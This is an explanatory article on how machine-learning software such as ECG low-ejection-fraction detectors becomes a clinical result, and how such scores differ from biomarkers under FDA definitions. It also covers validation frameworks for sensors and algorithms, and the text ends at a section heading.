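# Digital biomarkers derived from machine learning: clinical validation and regulation

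## How machine learning turns a signal into a clinical result

A digital biomarker is a characteristic of the body, such as heart rate from a wristband, measured with a sensor and its software as an indicator of health, disease or response to treatment. Machine learning has added many candidates. Developers collect many recorded examples with the right answers attached, and an automatic procedure adjusts a program until its output fits those answers, so the developers do not write out the program's rules themselves. They have used this method on heart tracings, movement, voice and medical images, and some of the resulting programs identify people with a disease from routine recordings in which a doctor would not have found it.

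Such a program outputs a number, but other steps are needed before and after that output for it to help anyone. The electrocardiogram (ECG) illustrates these steps. It records the small voltages that the beating heart produces at the skin, and it is inexpensive and routine in hospitals. Several companies now sell software that searches ECGs for signs of a low ejection fraction, which is the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber, the left ventricle, pushes out with each beat. Doctors have treatments that improve the outlook for patients whose ejection fraction is 40% or less. They normally measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, which a small clinic may not be able to offer.

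### From electrodes to a flag

In July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one of these programs, Tempus ECG-Low EF, for sale. The file that the FDA (2025) published with its decision describes the whole process from patient to result.

Electrodes on the chest and limbs measure voltage at the skin, and the ECG machine combines their signals into twelve "leads", each a view of the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. Tempus accepts only recordings made with "wet" electrodes, which use a conductive gel, on GE or Philips machines. Its clinical study also used machines from those two makers, so the restriction limits the program to equipment for which the company has evidence.

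The machine then turns the continuous voltage into numbers by sampling it 500 times a second. Ten seconds of recording give 5,000 values for each lead, or a table of 5,000 rows and 12 columns. *The feasibility of early detecting coronary artery disease using deep learning-based algorithm* uses only eight columns, because the other four can be calculated from two of those eight with simple arithmetic. All later steps in the software work only from a table like this.

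The next step is to clean the signal. The stethoscope with a built-in ECG in *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* uses one filter to remove the 50 or 60 Hz mains hum and another to remove slow drift in the baseline. A separate program grades the signal's quality. This process either turns the raw table into a usable one or rejects the recording, which Tempus calls "unclassifiable". Rejections can be common. In the main study of a competing program from Anumana, which the FDA (2023) cleared two years earlier, the quality checks rejected 2,040 of 16,000 records, or about 13%, and the program's accuracy figures cover only the records that passed.

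The model takes the usable table as input, along with the patient's age and sex in Tempus's case. Many ECG models are convolutional neural networks, which slide small sets of numerical weights, called parameters, along the tracing. Each set responds strongly to a particular local shape, and later layers combine the responses. *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model detecting acute coronary occlusion* describes a network that detects blocked coronary arteries and has about 60,000 parameters in the part that extracts features from each lead and about 150,000 in the part that weighs those features together.

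The model outputs a single score. For the low-ejection-fraction model in *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, the score is a value between 0 and 1, but it is not necessarily a probability. Tempus describes its score as "uncalibrated", which means that a score of 0.3 does not necessarily mean that 30 in 100 patients with that score have the condition. The company also describes the model as "locked", which means that its parameters no longer change, so the same recording always yields the same score.

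A threshold turns the score into a result. Tempus's software reports "Low LVEF Detected" for a score at or above the threshold and "Low LVEF Not Detected" for a lower one (LVEF is the left ventricular ejection fraction). People choose the threshold. Lowering it catches more patients who have the condition but also raises more false alarms. The coronary model has two thresholds. One maximised a statistical index of agreement with the true diagnoses, and the other gave the same rate of false alarms as the ECG criteria that doctors already use for heart attacks. The right choice depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless scan.

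The result then goes to the hospital's record system. With Anumana's updated version, which the FDA (2025) cleared in July 2025, a doctor can read it on a PC, tablet or phone, and the company expects users in primary, urgent and emergency care as well as cardiology. The doctor sees only a yes or a no, so a score that just reached the threshold produces the same message as one far above it. The doctor then decides what to do, and usually orders an echocardiogram after a positive result. Tempus instructs doctors not to start treatment based on the flag alone and warns that a negative result does not exclude the condition.

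### Training data, labels and test data

The parameters come from training data, which are past recordings, each labeled with the right answer. For its original program, Anumana used data from 93,722 patients in a Mayo Clinic database who had had an ECG and an echocardiogram within two weeks of each other. Each ECG was labeled by whether the echocardiogram showed an ejection fraction of 40% or less, which it did for 11% of the patients. During training, the computer repeatedly calculates a score for each recording, compares it with the label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Tempus used a larger set of 930,689 ECGs, and the developers of EchoNext, a model for several kinds of structural heart disease, used more than a million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart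 disease*.

A label can be no more accurate than its reference standard, the accepted method for deciding the true answer. Ejection fraction is measured, but other labels depend more on judgement. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* gives an example. Viz HCM, a program from the company Viz.ai, searches ECGs for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a rare thickening of the heart muscle. For each of the 3,196 test cases, one cardiologist reviewed the patient's chart and any images, and a second cardiologist checked 60 of the cases. If a patient had no images, a chart with no mention of the disease was enough for a negative label. Some patients labelled negative may therefore have had undiagnosed disease, and the study would have counted an error whenever the program correctly flagged one of them.

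A model with hundreds of thousands of parameters can also fit accidental features of its training data, such as a quirk of one hospital's equipment. This is called overfitting, and it makes the model perform very well on its training data and worse on other patients. The standard protection is to hold some data back from training. Anumana used half of its patients for training and 20% for tuning, when developers compare versions of a model and adjust its settings. It kept the remaining 30% as test data to measure the finished model's performance.

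The training and test data must come from different patients, because two ECGs from the same person resemble each other, and a model can do well on the second by having fitted the first. Viz.ai had 831,329 recordings from 301,106 people, and it used a code computed from each patient's anonymised identifier to assign all of that person's recordings to the same set. Even then, test data can share the peculiarities of the training data if both come from the same hospitals. For this type of device, the FDA requires a further test set from at least three geographically diverse sites that were not used for training.

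### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. Anumana's program reached a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 84.2% on Mayo patients set aside for testing. It reached 84.5% and 83.6% on records from four other US health systems, so its performance depended very little on the original data. Tempus reported a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 83% from its own four sites. Both companies had set 80% in advance as the threshold to exceed.

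These figures belong to one threshold. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a 2025 randomised trial among hospital inpatients, investigators wanted to keep false alarms at a clinically acceptable level. Their threshold gave a specificity of 89.1% at the price of a sensitivity of 72.4%. (They were looking for an ejection fraction of 50% or less, a milder abnormality, so the numbers do not rank their model against the others.)

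To judge a model independently of any one threshold, researchers calculate its sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold and plot them as a curve, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the rate of false alarms among healthy people on the horizontal. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. EchoNext reached 0.852 in the hospitals where its developers built it.

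A model can have a high AUC but low sensitivity at the threshold doctors use. Viz HCM had AUCs of 0.982 and 0.986 at two Boston hospitals and 0.948 at a third hospital, in Salem. Its sensitivity was 73.9% and 70.1% in Boston but only 57.5% in Salem, where it missed 31 of 73 patients with the disease. The Salem figure is uncertain because it is based on so few patients.

### Prevalence and predictive values

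A doctor with a flagged patient needs an answer to a different question: how likely is it that this person has the disease? The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who do not. Both depend on the test and also on prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the condition in the first place:

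PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a clinic gives 10,000 people a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The table shows the results when the condition is rare and when it is common.

| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 2,000 |
| True positives | 90 | 1,800 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 200 |
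| People without the condition | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| False positives | 495 | 400 |
| True negatives | 9,405 | 7,600 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 82% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 97.4% |

The test is the same in both columns. At 1% prevalence, it flags 585 people, 495 of them wrongly, because 5% of the 9,900 healthy people is more than 90% of the 100 sick people. The NPV of 99.9% is also less impressive than it seems, because telling all 10,000 people they were healthy would be right 99% of the time.

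The same arithmetic applies to a real program, Viz HCM. Its specificity was 99.1%, but the disease affects only about 0.2% of people, and at that prevalence Viz.ai calculated a PPV of 13.7%, or roughly six false alarms for every true case. The PPV in the study sample was 89% (199 true cases among the 224 people flagged) because Viz.ai had deliberately included enough patients to make up 9% of the sample. The FDA accepted the lower figure on the grounds that follow-up tests carry little risk and that the disease is hard to find by other means.

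Differences in prevalence also make it hard to compare products by PPV. Tempus reported a PPV of 38% and Anumana one of 30.5%, although their sensitivities and specificities were almost the same. Prevalence was 7.9% in Anumana's sample, while Tempus's figures imply about 11%. That difference accounts for the gap, so the higher PPV is not evidence of a better program. Both studies included only patients who had an echocardiogram within 30 days of the ECG. Doctors tend to order that scan when they already suspect a problem, so the PPV in a broader group of patients may well be lower.

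Developers can raise the chance that a positive result is correct by narrowing the group that takes the test. Pulmonary hypertension, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, affects about 1% of the population and up to 10% of people over 65 (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*). The Tempus program that the FDA cleared in August 2026 is for patients aged 40 or older who already have symptoms such as breathlessness or chest pain.

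### Who decides what

Developers choose the condition, the data, the labels, the threshold and what to claim about the product. *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) explains that US regulators judge a product by what its manufacturer says it is for. A change of wording alone can therefore make a product a medical device or stop it from being one. For example, a wearable sold with a claim to diagnose an irregular heartbeat is a medical device, but the same wearable is not necessarily one when it records heart rate in a drug trial.

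Device regulators decide whether a company may market the product for the use it claims. Clinicians decide whether to act on a result for a particular patient. Drug regulators decide separately whether a measurement can serve as evidence that a drug works, and a device clearance does not settle that question. At a public meeting in August 2026, FDA officials cautioned trial sponsors against confusing the two regulatory decisions, according to *FDA officials review best practices for validating digitally derived endpoints*, a news report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

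The checks on a candidate biomarker follow the order in which the signal is processed. Goldsack and colleagues start with verification, which establishes that the sensor records the physical quantity correctly. Analytical validation then tests whether the algorithm turns that recording into the intended measurement, and clinical validation tests whether the measurement reflects the patient's condition in the intended population. For a predictive model, clinical validation includes testing the finished model on new patients and comparing its predicted probabilities with observed outcomes. The last check is for clinical utility, which means that giving doctors the result improves patients' health or care.

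## What separates a biomarker from a predictive score

ECG software such as Tempus's produces a number that tends to be higher in people with a weak heart. Whether such a number counts as a biomarker depends on the definition. US regulators use the one in the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary compiled by the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's medical research agency.

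### The FDA-NIH definition

In the glossary, a biomarker is "a defined characteristic that is measured as an indicator" of normal biology, a disease process, or the body's response to an exposure or treatment.

A characteristic is a property of the body, which may be molecular, histologic (visible in tissue under a microscope), radiographic (visible on a scan) or physiologic, such as blood pressure. "Defined" means that someone has specified the property, as with blood glucose. If a model detects diabetes from some pattern in a recording, that pattern is not a defined characteristic, at least until someone can say what it is.

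The working group distinguishes the characteristic being measured from the assay, which is the procedure that detects it, and the measurement, which is the value obtained. A complete "test, tool, or instrument" also includes the criteria for interpreting that value. With blood pressure, the pressure in the arteries is the biomarker, the cuff is part of the tool, and 150 mmHg is a measurement. A machine-learning program that turns a signal into a value is also part of the tool, so companies that call their algorithm a biomarker are confusing the tool with the characteristic it measures.

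A biomarker can indicate a disease without causing it, so it can be useful for detecting the disease but not as a target for treatment. Fever, for example, indicates infection, but lowering the temperature does not cure the infection.

The working group sorts biomarkers into seven categories by what people use them for.

| Category | What the biomarker indicates | Digital example |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility/risk | The potential to develop a disease that the person does not yet apparently have | Inflammation of the heart's arteries, estimated from a CT scan, in a person with no apparent artery disease |
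| Diagnostic | The presence of a disease or one of its subtypes | Atrial fibrillation found with a watch's optical sensor |
| Monitoring | The state of a disease, from repeated measurements | Gait in people with Huntington's disease, from motion sensors on the chest and limbs |
| Prognostic | The likelihood of an event, recurrence or progression in people who have the disease | The same arterial inflammation in a person with known artery disease |
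| Predictive | Who is more likely than similar people to benefit from a treatment, or to suffer harm from it | A movement pattern, recorded at the wrist, that picks out the people with Parkinson's disease whom a certain drug helps most |
| Response | A biological response to a treatment or exposure | A change in tremor and slowness, recorded at the wrist, after a dose of the Parkinson's drug levodopa |
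| Safety | The likelihood, presence or extent of toxicity | A longer QT interval (a stretch of the ECG) after a drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm |

The diagnostic, monitoring and response examples come from *Digital biomarkers* by Vasudevan, Saha and colleagues (2022). They warn that the published examples they chose may lack the evidence a regulator would want. The other examples here only illustrate the categories, and the predictive one is invented. Arterial inflammation appears twice because the category depends on the use, so the same measurement is a risk biomarker in one person and a prognostic biomarker in another.

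"Predictive" is the category most likely to mislead. Suppose 20% of patients with a feature die within five years, compared with 5% of patients without it, and a drug changes neither figure. The feature is prognostic because it forecasts death, but it is no reason to prescribe the drug. Now suppose 20% of untreated patients die whether or not they have the feature, and the drug lowers this to 10% only in those who have it. The feature is then a predictive biomarker. To find one, researchers have to compare treated with untreated patients, both among those with the feature and among those without it.

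A predictive score, by contrast, is a model output that ranks people by their likelihood of a diagnosis or future event, or gives each person a probability. Most forecast what will happen to a patient but do not indicate which treatment would help. Under the glossary's definitions, their use is diagnostic or prognostic, even though their makers often call them predictive.

### Digital biomarkers and clinical outcomes

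By 2022 several definitions of "digital biomarker" were in circulation. Vasudevan and colleagues at the FDA published the agency's own, which defines it as a "characteristic or set of characteristics, collected from digital health technologies", that indicates the same three things as any other biomarker. Digital health technology is the FDA's broad term for systems that use computing platforms, connectivity, software and sensors for health. So "digital" describes how the value reaches the doctor, and the rest of the biomarker definition still applies. The definition includes a "set of characteristics" because one or several devices can record several things at once, and developers can combine them into one biomarker.

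Their main worry was that some of the other definitions mixed biomarkers with clinical outcome assessments, which measure how a patient feels, functions or survives. The glossary excludes these from biomarkers. In a trial of a heart failure drug, for example, ejection fraction is a biomarker of the heart's output, while the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire records how the patient feels. A drug could improve one without changing the other. If a company and a regulator disagree on whether a sensor provides a biomarker or a clinical outcome assessment, they will also disagree on what evidence it needs.

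Digital biomarkers and clinical outcome assessments can be hard to tell apart when both come from a sensor. Vasudevan and colleagues imagine a person tapping a phone screen in a structured exercise. If researchers record the position and timing of the taps to look for an early sign of a neurological disorder, the result is a digital biomarker. If they use the same exercise, and perhaps even the same numbers, to find out how well the person's hand works, the result is a performance outcome, one of the four types of clinical outcome assessment. (The other types rely on reports by the patient, a clinician or another observer, such as the patient's partner.)

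Gait measurement is a real example of this problem. Vasudevan and colleagues list gait in Huntington's disease, recorded by motion sensors, as a monitoring biomarker. The glossary lists gait speed, including speed measured by ankle sensors, as a performance outcome. Both can be right, because slower walking may indicate damage to the brain and is itself a loss of function. But a developer has to choose which claim to make and then support it.

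In August 2026 the FDA adopted the term "digitally derived measure", which its *Key Considerations for the Development and Use of Digitally Derived Measures* (2026) defines as any measure derived from data that a digital health technology collected. Such a measure may serve as a biomarker, a clinical outcome assessment or one part of an endpoint that combines several kinds of data. The agency's running example is the length of a heart patient's unbroken bouts of walking. Developers can use the term before they settle a measure's category, but calling an outcome assessment a digitally derived measure does not make it a biomarker, and a sponsor still has to name the aspect of health that the measure should capture.

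### Five tests

The definitions suggest five tests for telling a biomarker from a predictive score.

The most important difference is whether the output refers to a named characteristic that exists apart from the label used in training. For example, the FDA has reviewed software for pulmonary capillary wedge pressure, the pressure that builds up behind a failing left ventricle. Doctors normally measure this pressure by threading a catheter through the heart. According to the FDA's letter to the maker, the software estimates it without a catheter and sorts certain heart failure patients into those above and below 18 mmHg. The pressure exists whether or not anyone runs the software, and a catheter measurement can show that the software is wrong. Another type of device in the FDA's classification database takes physiological signals and gives "the presence, absence, or likelihood of coronary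 artery disease". Its output names a diagnosis but not a characteristic that indicates it. Delivery Date AI, which the FDA authorised in February 2026, is further still from a measurement. According to Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI (DEN250007)*, it analyses ultrasound images and predicts a date of birth, which only the birth itself can confirm.

A biomarker's value should also mean the same thing at different sites and in different versions of the software. A pressure of 18 mmHg is the same in Boston and Oxford, but a score of 0.3 from one ECG program has no fixed relation to 0.3 from a competitor's, or from the same program after its maker retrains it. The FDA's 2026 paper lists software version changes among the sources of error in a digitally derived measure.

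There should also be a biological reason why the disease would change the characteristic. The definition does not require a complete mechanism, but the characteristic must indicate a biological process, and a model that has fitted a quirk of one hospital's equipment indicates nothing about the patient. The working group sets a higher standard for a biomarker used as a "validated" substitute for patient benefit in a drug trial, which needs both a clear mechanistic rationale and strong clinical data.

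The remaining tests are whether the developer has stated a context of use, and whether anyone has tested the claim in that context. A context of use is a full statement of how a tool will be used and why. "Measures overnight heart rate in adults with heart failure, to detect a response to treatment over 12 weeks" is much closer to one than "measures stress", and is specific enough to test. The working group calls a biomarker fit for purpose when its level of validation is sufficient for its proposed use, so evidence from one context does not automatically carry over to another. Good predictive scores also pass both tests.

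### Four cases

Atrial fibrillation detected by a watch is the easiest case. The heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting properly, which makes the pulse irregular. The watch shines light into the skin, records how much comes back as blood pulses through, and classifies the rhythm. Vasudevan and colleagues give this as their example of a diagnostic biomarker. The named characteristic is the irregularity of the pulse, which has a simple biological cause, and a doctor can check the result with an ECG. An irregular rhythm also means the same thing on any brand of watch, even if some brands miss more of it. The context of use still varies. A watch that is good enough for deciding whether to send a healthy 60-year-old for an ECG may not be good enough for counting the hours a trial participant spends in fibrillation.

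Ejection fraction inferred from an ECG is harder to classify. Ejection fraction is a textbook biomarker, with a definition, a unit and an accepted method of measurement. Some software measures it from ultrasound images, and the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* places one such program in a class of "quantitative imaging software". But the ECG programs from Tempus and Anumana give only a yes or no. Developers trained Tempus's score to separate two groups of patients, so a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a weaker heart than 0.6, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 in one patient is not evidence of recovery.

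The ECG output is therefore a predictive score whose target is a biomarker. It has a plausible biological basis, because damaged or stretched heart muscle conducts electricity differently. It also has a clear context of use and has undergone substantial testing. These are good reasons to use the program to decide who should have an echocardiogram, but they don't justify recording its score in a patient's notes as though it were an ejection fraction.

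"Brain age" is the hardest of the four. Researchers train a model on brain scans from healthy people of known ages until it can estimate a person's age from a scan. They then apply it to a new person and subtract:

brain-age gap = age estimated from the scan − actual age

If a model predicts an age of 67 from a 60-year-old's brain scan, that person has a gap of +7 years. The usual interpretation is that their brain has aged faster than normal. This idea has some biological basis, because brains shrink and change with age. Researchers have also found larger average gaps in groups with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease.

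But the model was trained to predict actual age, which was already known, so the proposed biomarker is the model's error, the gap between predicted and actual age. A perfect model would give everyone a gap of zero, including people with dementia, so improving the model's accuracy could destroy the signal researchers want to measure. A useless model that predicted the average age of 50 for everyone would give every 30-year-old a gap of +20 and every 70-year-old a gap of −20. Real models fall between these extremes. They tend to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people, and researchers have to correct for this before comparing people's gaps. Two models with different errors can also give the same person different gaps, which makes it hard for the gap to have a stable meaning.

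A single scan cannot establish how fast a brain is ageing. A brain that has always been a little small may look the same at 60 as one that has shrunk quickly since middle age. Researchers would have to scan the same people again years later and show that those with large brain-age gaps (predicted age minus actual age) were losing tissue faster. Until a model passes such a check, its gap is a score that correlates with disease but is named after a biological process. The same scan also shows the volume of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. The case for calling that volume a biomarker is much stronger, since anyone can outline the structure and measure it.

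A hospital deterioration score is clearly a predictive score rather than a biomarker. It combines vital signs, blood results and other entries in the patient's record to estimate the chance that an inpatient will soon die or move to intensive care. Several of its inputs, including heart rate and blood oxygen, are biomarkers, but its output is not, because the events it predicts depend partly on the hospital. A hospital with few free intensive care beds may keep a patient on an ordinary ward when another hospital would have moved them. The score also does not track a single biological process, since it may rise because of infection, bleeding or heart failure. A well-tested score may still be more useful than any one biomarker to a nurse who needs to know which patient to see first.

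### CaRi-Heart

CaRi-Heart, from the Oxford company Caristo Diagnostics, combines a candidate biomarker and a predictive score in one product. It analyses CT coronary angiograms, which are scans of the heart's arteries that doctors mainly use to look for narrowing or blockage by fatty plaque. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments and technologies to use. Its *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in adults with suspected coronary artery disease* (2026) notes that about 81% of people in a large UK group who had the scan had no obstructive disease. Doctors usually reassure and discharge these patients, but some later have heart attacks.

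The software produces three main outputs. NICE did not independently evaluate its descriptions of them, which are based largely on information from the company. The first output, the fat attenuation index (FAI), is measured in the fat around the arteries. Attenuation is how strongly tissue weakens the X-ray beam, and inflammation in an artery wall alters it by changing the makeup of the nearby fat. The program reports an FAI for each of the three main arteries. Technical, anatomical and biological factors also affect the FAI, so the second output, the FAI-Score, restates it as a percentile among people of the same age and sex in a reference population. The third, CaRi-Heart Risk, combines the inflammation measures with plaque, narrowing and clinical risk factors such as smoking and diabetes to estimate the patient's risk of death from heart disease.

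The FAI does well on the tests because it is a defined property of a defined tissue, and there is a biological account of why it should indicate inflammation. The FAI-Score keeps that link but also depends on the reference population, so the 80th percentile for a 45-year-old man and for a 70-year-old woman may correspond to different attenuations. CaRi-Heart Risk is a predictive score because it combines the scan with smoking and age, and the result does not correspond to any separate characteristic.

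Even the meaning of CaRi-Heart's risk figure differs between countries. The version sold in the UK, as described by NICE, estimates the risk of cardiac death over 8 years. The US version estimates the risk of cardiovascular death over 10 years, according to Caristo Diagnostics (2026). Cardiovascular death is normally the wider category because it includes deaths from stroke. Since both the outcome and the period differ, a 6% result from one version is not equivalent to 6% from the other.

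The US version reached the market through the De Novo route, by which the FDA classifies new types of low- or moderate-risk device. The company announced the authorisation on 29 July 2026 (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Grants De Novo Authorization for Coronary Inflammation Quantification Technology*). Caristo Diagnostics presents CaRi-Heart as the first technology authorised in the United States to quantify coronary inflammation from routine scans, and adds that the analysis "also generates" the risk score. The trade publication MedTech Dive instead describes the authorised device as one that estimates the risk of cardiovascular death over 10 years. Neither account quotes the indications for use, which are the exact claims that the FDA permits. The accounts support the conclusion that the authorised product provides both outputs, but they do not establish that the FDA accepted the FAI-Score as a valid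 measure of inflammation in its own right.

The main UK study followed more than 40,000 people at eight hospitals for a median of 2.7 years, as MedTech Dive reports, and patients without obstructive disease accounted for two-thirds of the major cardiac events and cardiac deaths. A smaller group of 3,393 patients had a median follow-up of 7.7 years. Diagnostic Imaging (2024) reports that patients with a high FAI-Score had a more than sixfold higher risk of cardiac death than those with a low or medium score. This is strong evidence that the score is prognostic but weaker evidence that it measures inflammation, because many factors unrelated to inflammation also predict death. Showing that it does would require comparing the score with tissue samples or another measure of inflammation.

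Caristo Diagnostics is developing a version of its FAI-Score for CT scans without dye, which are quicker and usually cheaper. Hodson (2026) reports in *New Data Validates FAI-Score Biomarker, Highlights Potential Non-Contrast Cardiac CT Opportunity* that patients with a high FAI-Score on these scans had higher cardiovascular mortality even when the scan showed no calcium in their arteries. This result is what matters for forecasting deaths, but to claim that the score measures the same characteristic on both kinds of scan, the company also needs to show that the same person gets about the same value on each.

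### A difference of kind or of evidence

There is a good case against drawing any line between biomarkers and scores, and for treating a score with enough evidence behind it as a biomarker. Risk biomarkers are themselves predictions. Few doctors would measure cholesterol in healthy people if it did not predict heart disease. The working group's standard for clinical validation is that a tool "acceptably identifies, measures, or predicts the concept of interest", and the FDA repeated those words in its 2026 paper. All measurement also involves some inference. A watch, for example, infers the heart's rhythm from reflected light. And if a digital biomarker can be a "set of characteristics", a model that combines 200 of them seems to qualify.

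The FDA's 2026 paper also supports this view. It lists four ways to show that a measure is clinically valid: it can match the impressions of patients, caregivers or clinicians, stay steady when they report no change, follow the changes they report, or distinguish groups whose disease status is known. The agency joins these with "or", so one is enough, and any classifier with a high AUC can do the last.

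The objection is right about validation but wrong about the definition of a biomarker. Clinical validation is a standard for tools of every kind, and meeting it does not make something a biomarker. A good questionnaire meets it but is not a biomarker, because the glossary excludes measures of how people feel. According to the FDA's paper, clinical validation confirms that a measure captures what it is meant to and tracks changes in the patient's condition. A score that has only separated sick people from healthy ones has not yet met that standard.

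A biomarker can predict outcomes and still differ from a predictive score. Cholesterol predicts heart attacks, but it could be measured even if nobody had them, whereas a 10-year risk of death is defined only in terms of deaths. When treatment improves and fewer people die, an old risk model begins to overstate the danger for patients who are physically no different from earlier ones, while their cholesterol readings remain correct. In a drug trial, a fall in cholesterol is a change in the body. A fall in a combined risk score might come from the drug or from participants quitting smoking, and age, one of the score's largest components, cannot decrease.

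Whether an output measures a named characteristic determines what kind of output it is, but how far anyone should trust it depends on the evidence. CaRi-Heart's history in England shows the difference. In March 2023 NICE restricted it to research and asked for data on patients' outcomes, doctors' decisions, costs and how well the product predicted risk in a UK population. NICE's *Review decision* (2025) found that new evidence could materially affect that advice. On 2 December 2026 NICE recommended CaRi-Heart for everyone who has a cardiac CT scan after chest pain, according to *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use*, from the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, which backed the research behind the product. NICE changed its advice after more evidence had accumulated, while the FAI was still a biomarker and CaRi-Heart Risk was still a score.

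A predictive score can lead researchers to a biomarker. If they identify the ECG feature that a low-ejection-fraction model responds to, define it, and measure it without the model, they will have a candidate biomarker. More data on the score's accuracy would not achieve this, however large the study. The developer of a score can therefore claim only the prediction and test that, or claim to measure a named characteristic, in which case they must also show that the sensor and algorithm measure it.

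## Checking the sensor and the algorithm

Many developers check a sensor and its algorithm with V3, a framework that Goldsack and colleagues published in 2020. Its three parts are verification, analytical validation and clinical validation. In 2025, *V3+ extends the V3 framework to ensure user-centricity and scalability*, by Bakker, Barge and colleagues, added usability validation, which covers whether people can use the product correctly. The parts are modular, so a change to one does not always mean repeating the others, but moving to a new group of patients may mean repeating everything except verification.

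The FDA's 2026 paper on digitally derived measures applies these checks to the length of walking bouts (unbroken stretches of walking) in people with cardiovascular disease. A wearable sensor records acceleration, one algorithm converts the acceleration into steps, and another groups the steps into bouts and calculates how long each bout lasts. The agency expects the developer to explain why bout length captures these patients' walking better than a total step count. One plausible reason is that a total can't distinguish a patient who takes 4,000 steps a day on a single long walk from one who takes them on dozens of trips between the chair and the kitchen.

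### Verification

An accelerometer contains a tiny mass that shifts when the device moves, changing an electrical property that the electronics convert into a number. To verify the sensor, engineers fix it to a bench that shakes with a known acceleration and compare the sensor's readings with that value. They check that the readings are accurate and precise and remain so over time, and that units of the same model agree. They set the pass mark beforehand, for example an error of no more than 0.02 g on each axis, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity.

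This test needs the sensor's raw output, before software has turned it into steps. Manufacturers often withhold that output, either because sending it drains the battery or because a competitor could use it to work out their algorithms. Goldsack and colleagues point out that only the manufacturer can then complete the verification. The FDA lets trial sponsors rely on the manufacturer's data.

Little of this work is published in journals. *Digital Health Technologies for Alzheimer’s Disease and Related Dementias*, a 2024 survey, found clinical validation in 69% of the evidence and analytical validation in 34%, but only three papers reported verification. Manufacturers may have done the unreported tests privately, but outsiders cannot check them.

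### Usability validation

A sensor that works in the lab can still fail in a patient's home. Bakker and colleagues cite a Parkinson's study that lost tremor data for half of its participants because they had accidentally switched off a permission on the device. They also cite a recalled blood glucose monitor that could change its units when someone inserted the battery. The same blood sugar is 100 in one unit and 5.6 in the other, so a patient who missed the change could badly misjudge a reading.

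Usability validation has four steps. The developer first describes who will use the product, where and how, then lists the mistakes users could make and the harm each could cause. Small groups, often of five people or fewer at first, try prototypes, and the developer redesigns whatever confuses them. Finally, a representative sample of users tries the finished product without help from the researchers, and the developer compares the results with pass marks set in advance. For the walking sensor, a pass mark might be that 90% of patients attach it correctly.

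Bakker and colleagues consider five to ten people per user group too few for the final usability test, because such a small sample cannot include enough variety in age, dexterity or severity of disease. An old rule of thumb is that this many people will uncover 80% of the mistakes. Existing approval may not be enough if a trial uses a device differently from how it was designed to be used. For example, a trial that uses a one-night home sleep test for seven nights probably needs new usability data.

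### Choosing a reference measure

Analytical validation is the first check that needs human subjects. Researchers specify who will wear the sensor and where on the body, then compare the algorithm's output with a reference measure. For step counts, the reference is often a person who watches and counts. The FDA asks for more evidence when more depends on the measure. If the measure is the main endpoint of a pivotal trial, the FDA expects a new study in the intended patients, with performance thresholds set beforehand. For an exploratory endpoint, existing data may be enough.

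References differ in quality, and Bakker, McClenahan and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures for the Analytical Validation*, rank them from best to worst:

| Type of comparison | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defining reference | The technology that sets the medical definition | Recordings of brain, eye and muscle activity, for stages of sleep |
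| Principal reference | Another objective recording that researchers can keep and re-analyse | A sensor for air pressure at the nose, for breathing rate |
| Manual reference | Observation by a trained professional | A nurse counting chest movements, for breathing rate |
| Reported reference | A report by the patient or a lay observer | A sleep diary, for time in bed |
| New manual comparator | A method of observation developed for the study | Experts marking scratching on overnight video |
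| New reported comparator | A diary or report developed for the study | A purpose-built diary of daily activities |
| Anchor | A related measure in different units | A doctor's 0–4 rating, for the size of a tremor |

They accept a weaker reference only if the better one would put participants at unacceptable risk or would not suit the patients or the intended use. For example, the defining reference for blood pressure is a catheter in an artery, so an automatic cuff may be the better choice for a study of healthy volunteers. Cost and convenience are rarely sufficient reasons.

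A respected laboratory method can be the wrong reference. Goldsack and colleagues describe a comparison in which body-worn motion sensors agreed poorly with a pressure-sensitive walking mat on the differences between left and right steps. Because the two devices measure different things, the disagreement did not show that the wearables were wrong. Goldsack and colleagues also warn against validating each new version of a product only against the previous one, because small errors can build up over successive versions.

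The best reference may work only in a laboratory, while patients will wear the sensor at home. Bakker, McClenahan and colleagues recommend keeping the better reference and finding out why home results might differ. If heat or humidity affects the sensor, it needs more verification, and if patients put it on wrongly, it needs more usability testing. But if people walk differently at home and the algorithm makes different errors as a result, researchers should add a home study, even with a weaker reference.

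### When no reference exists

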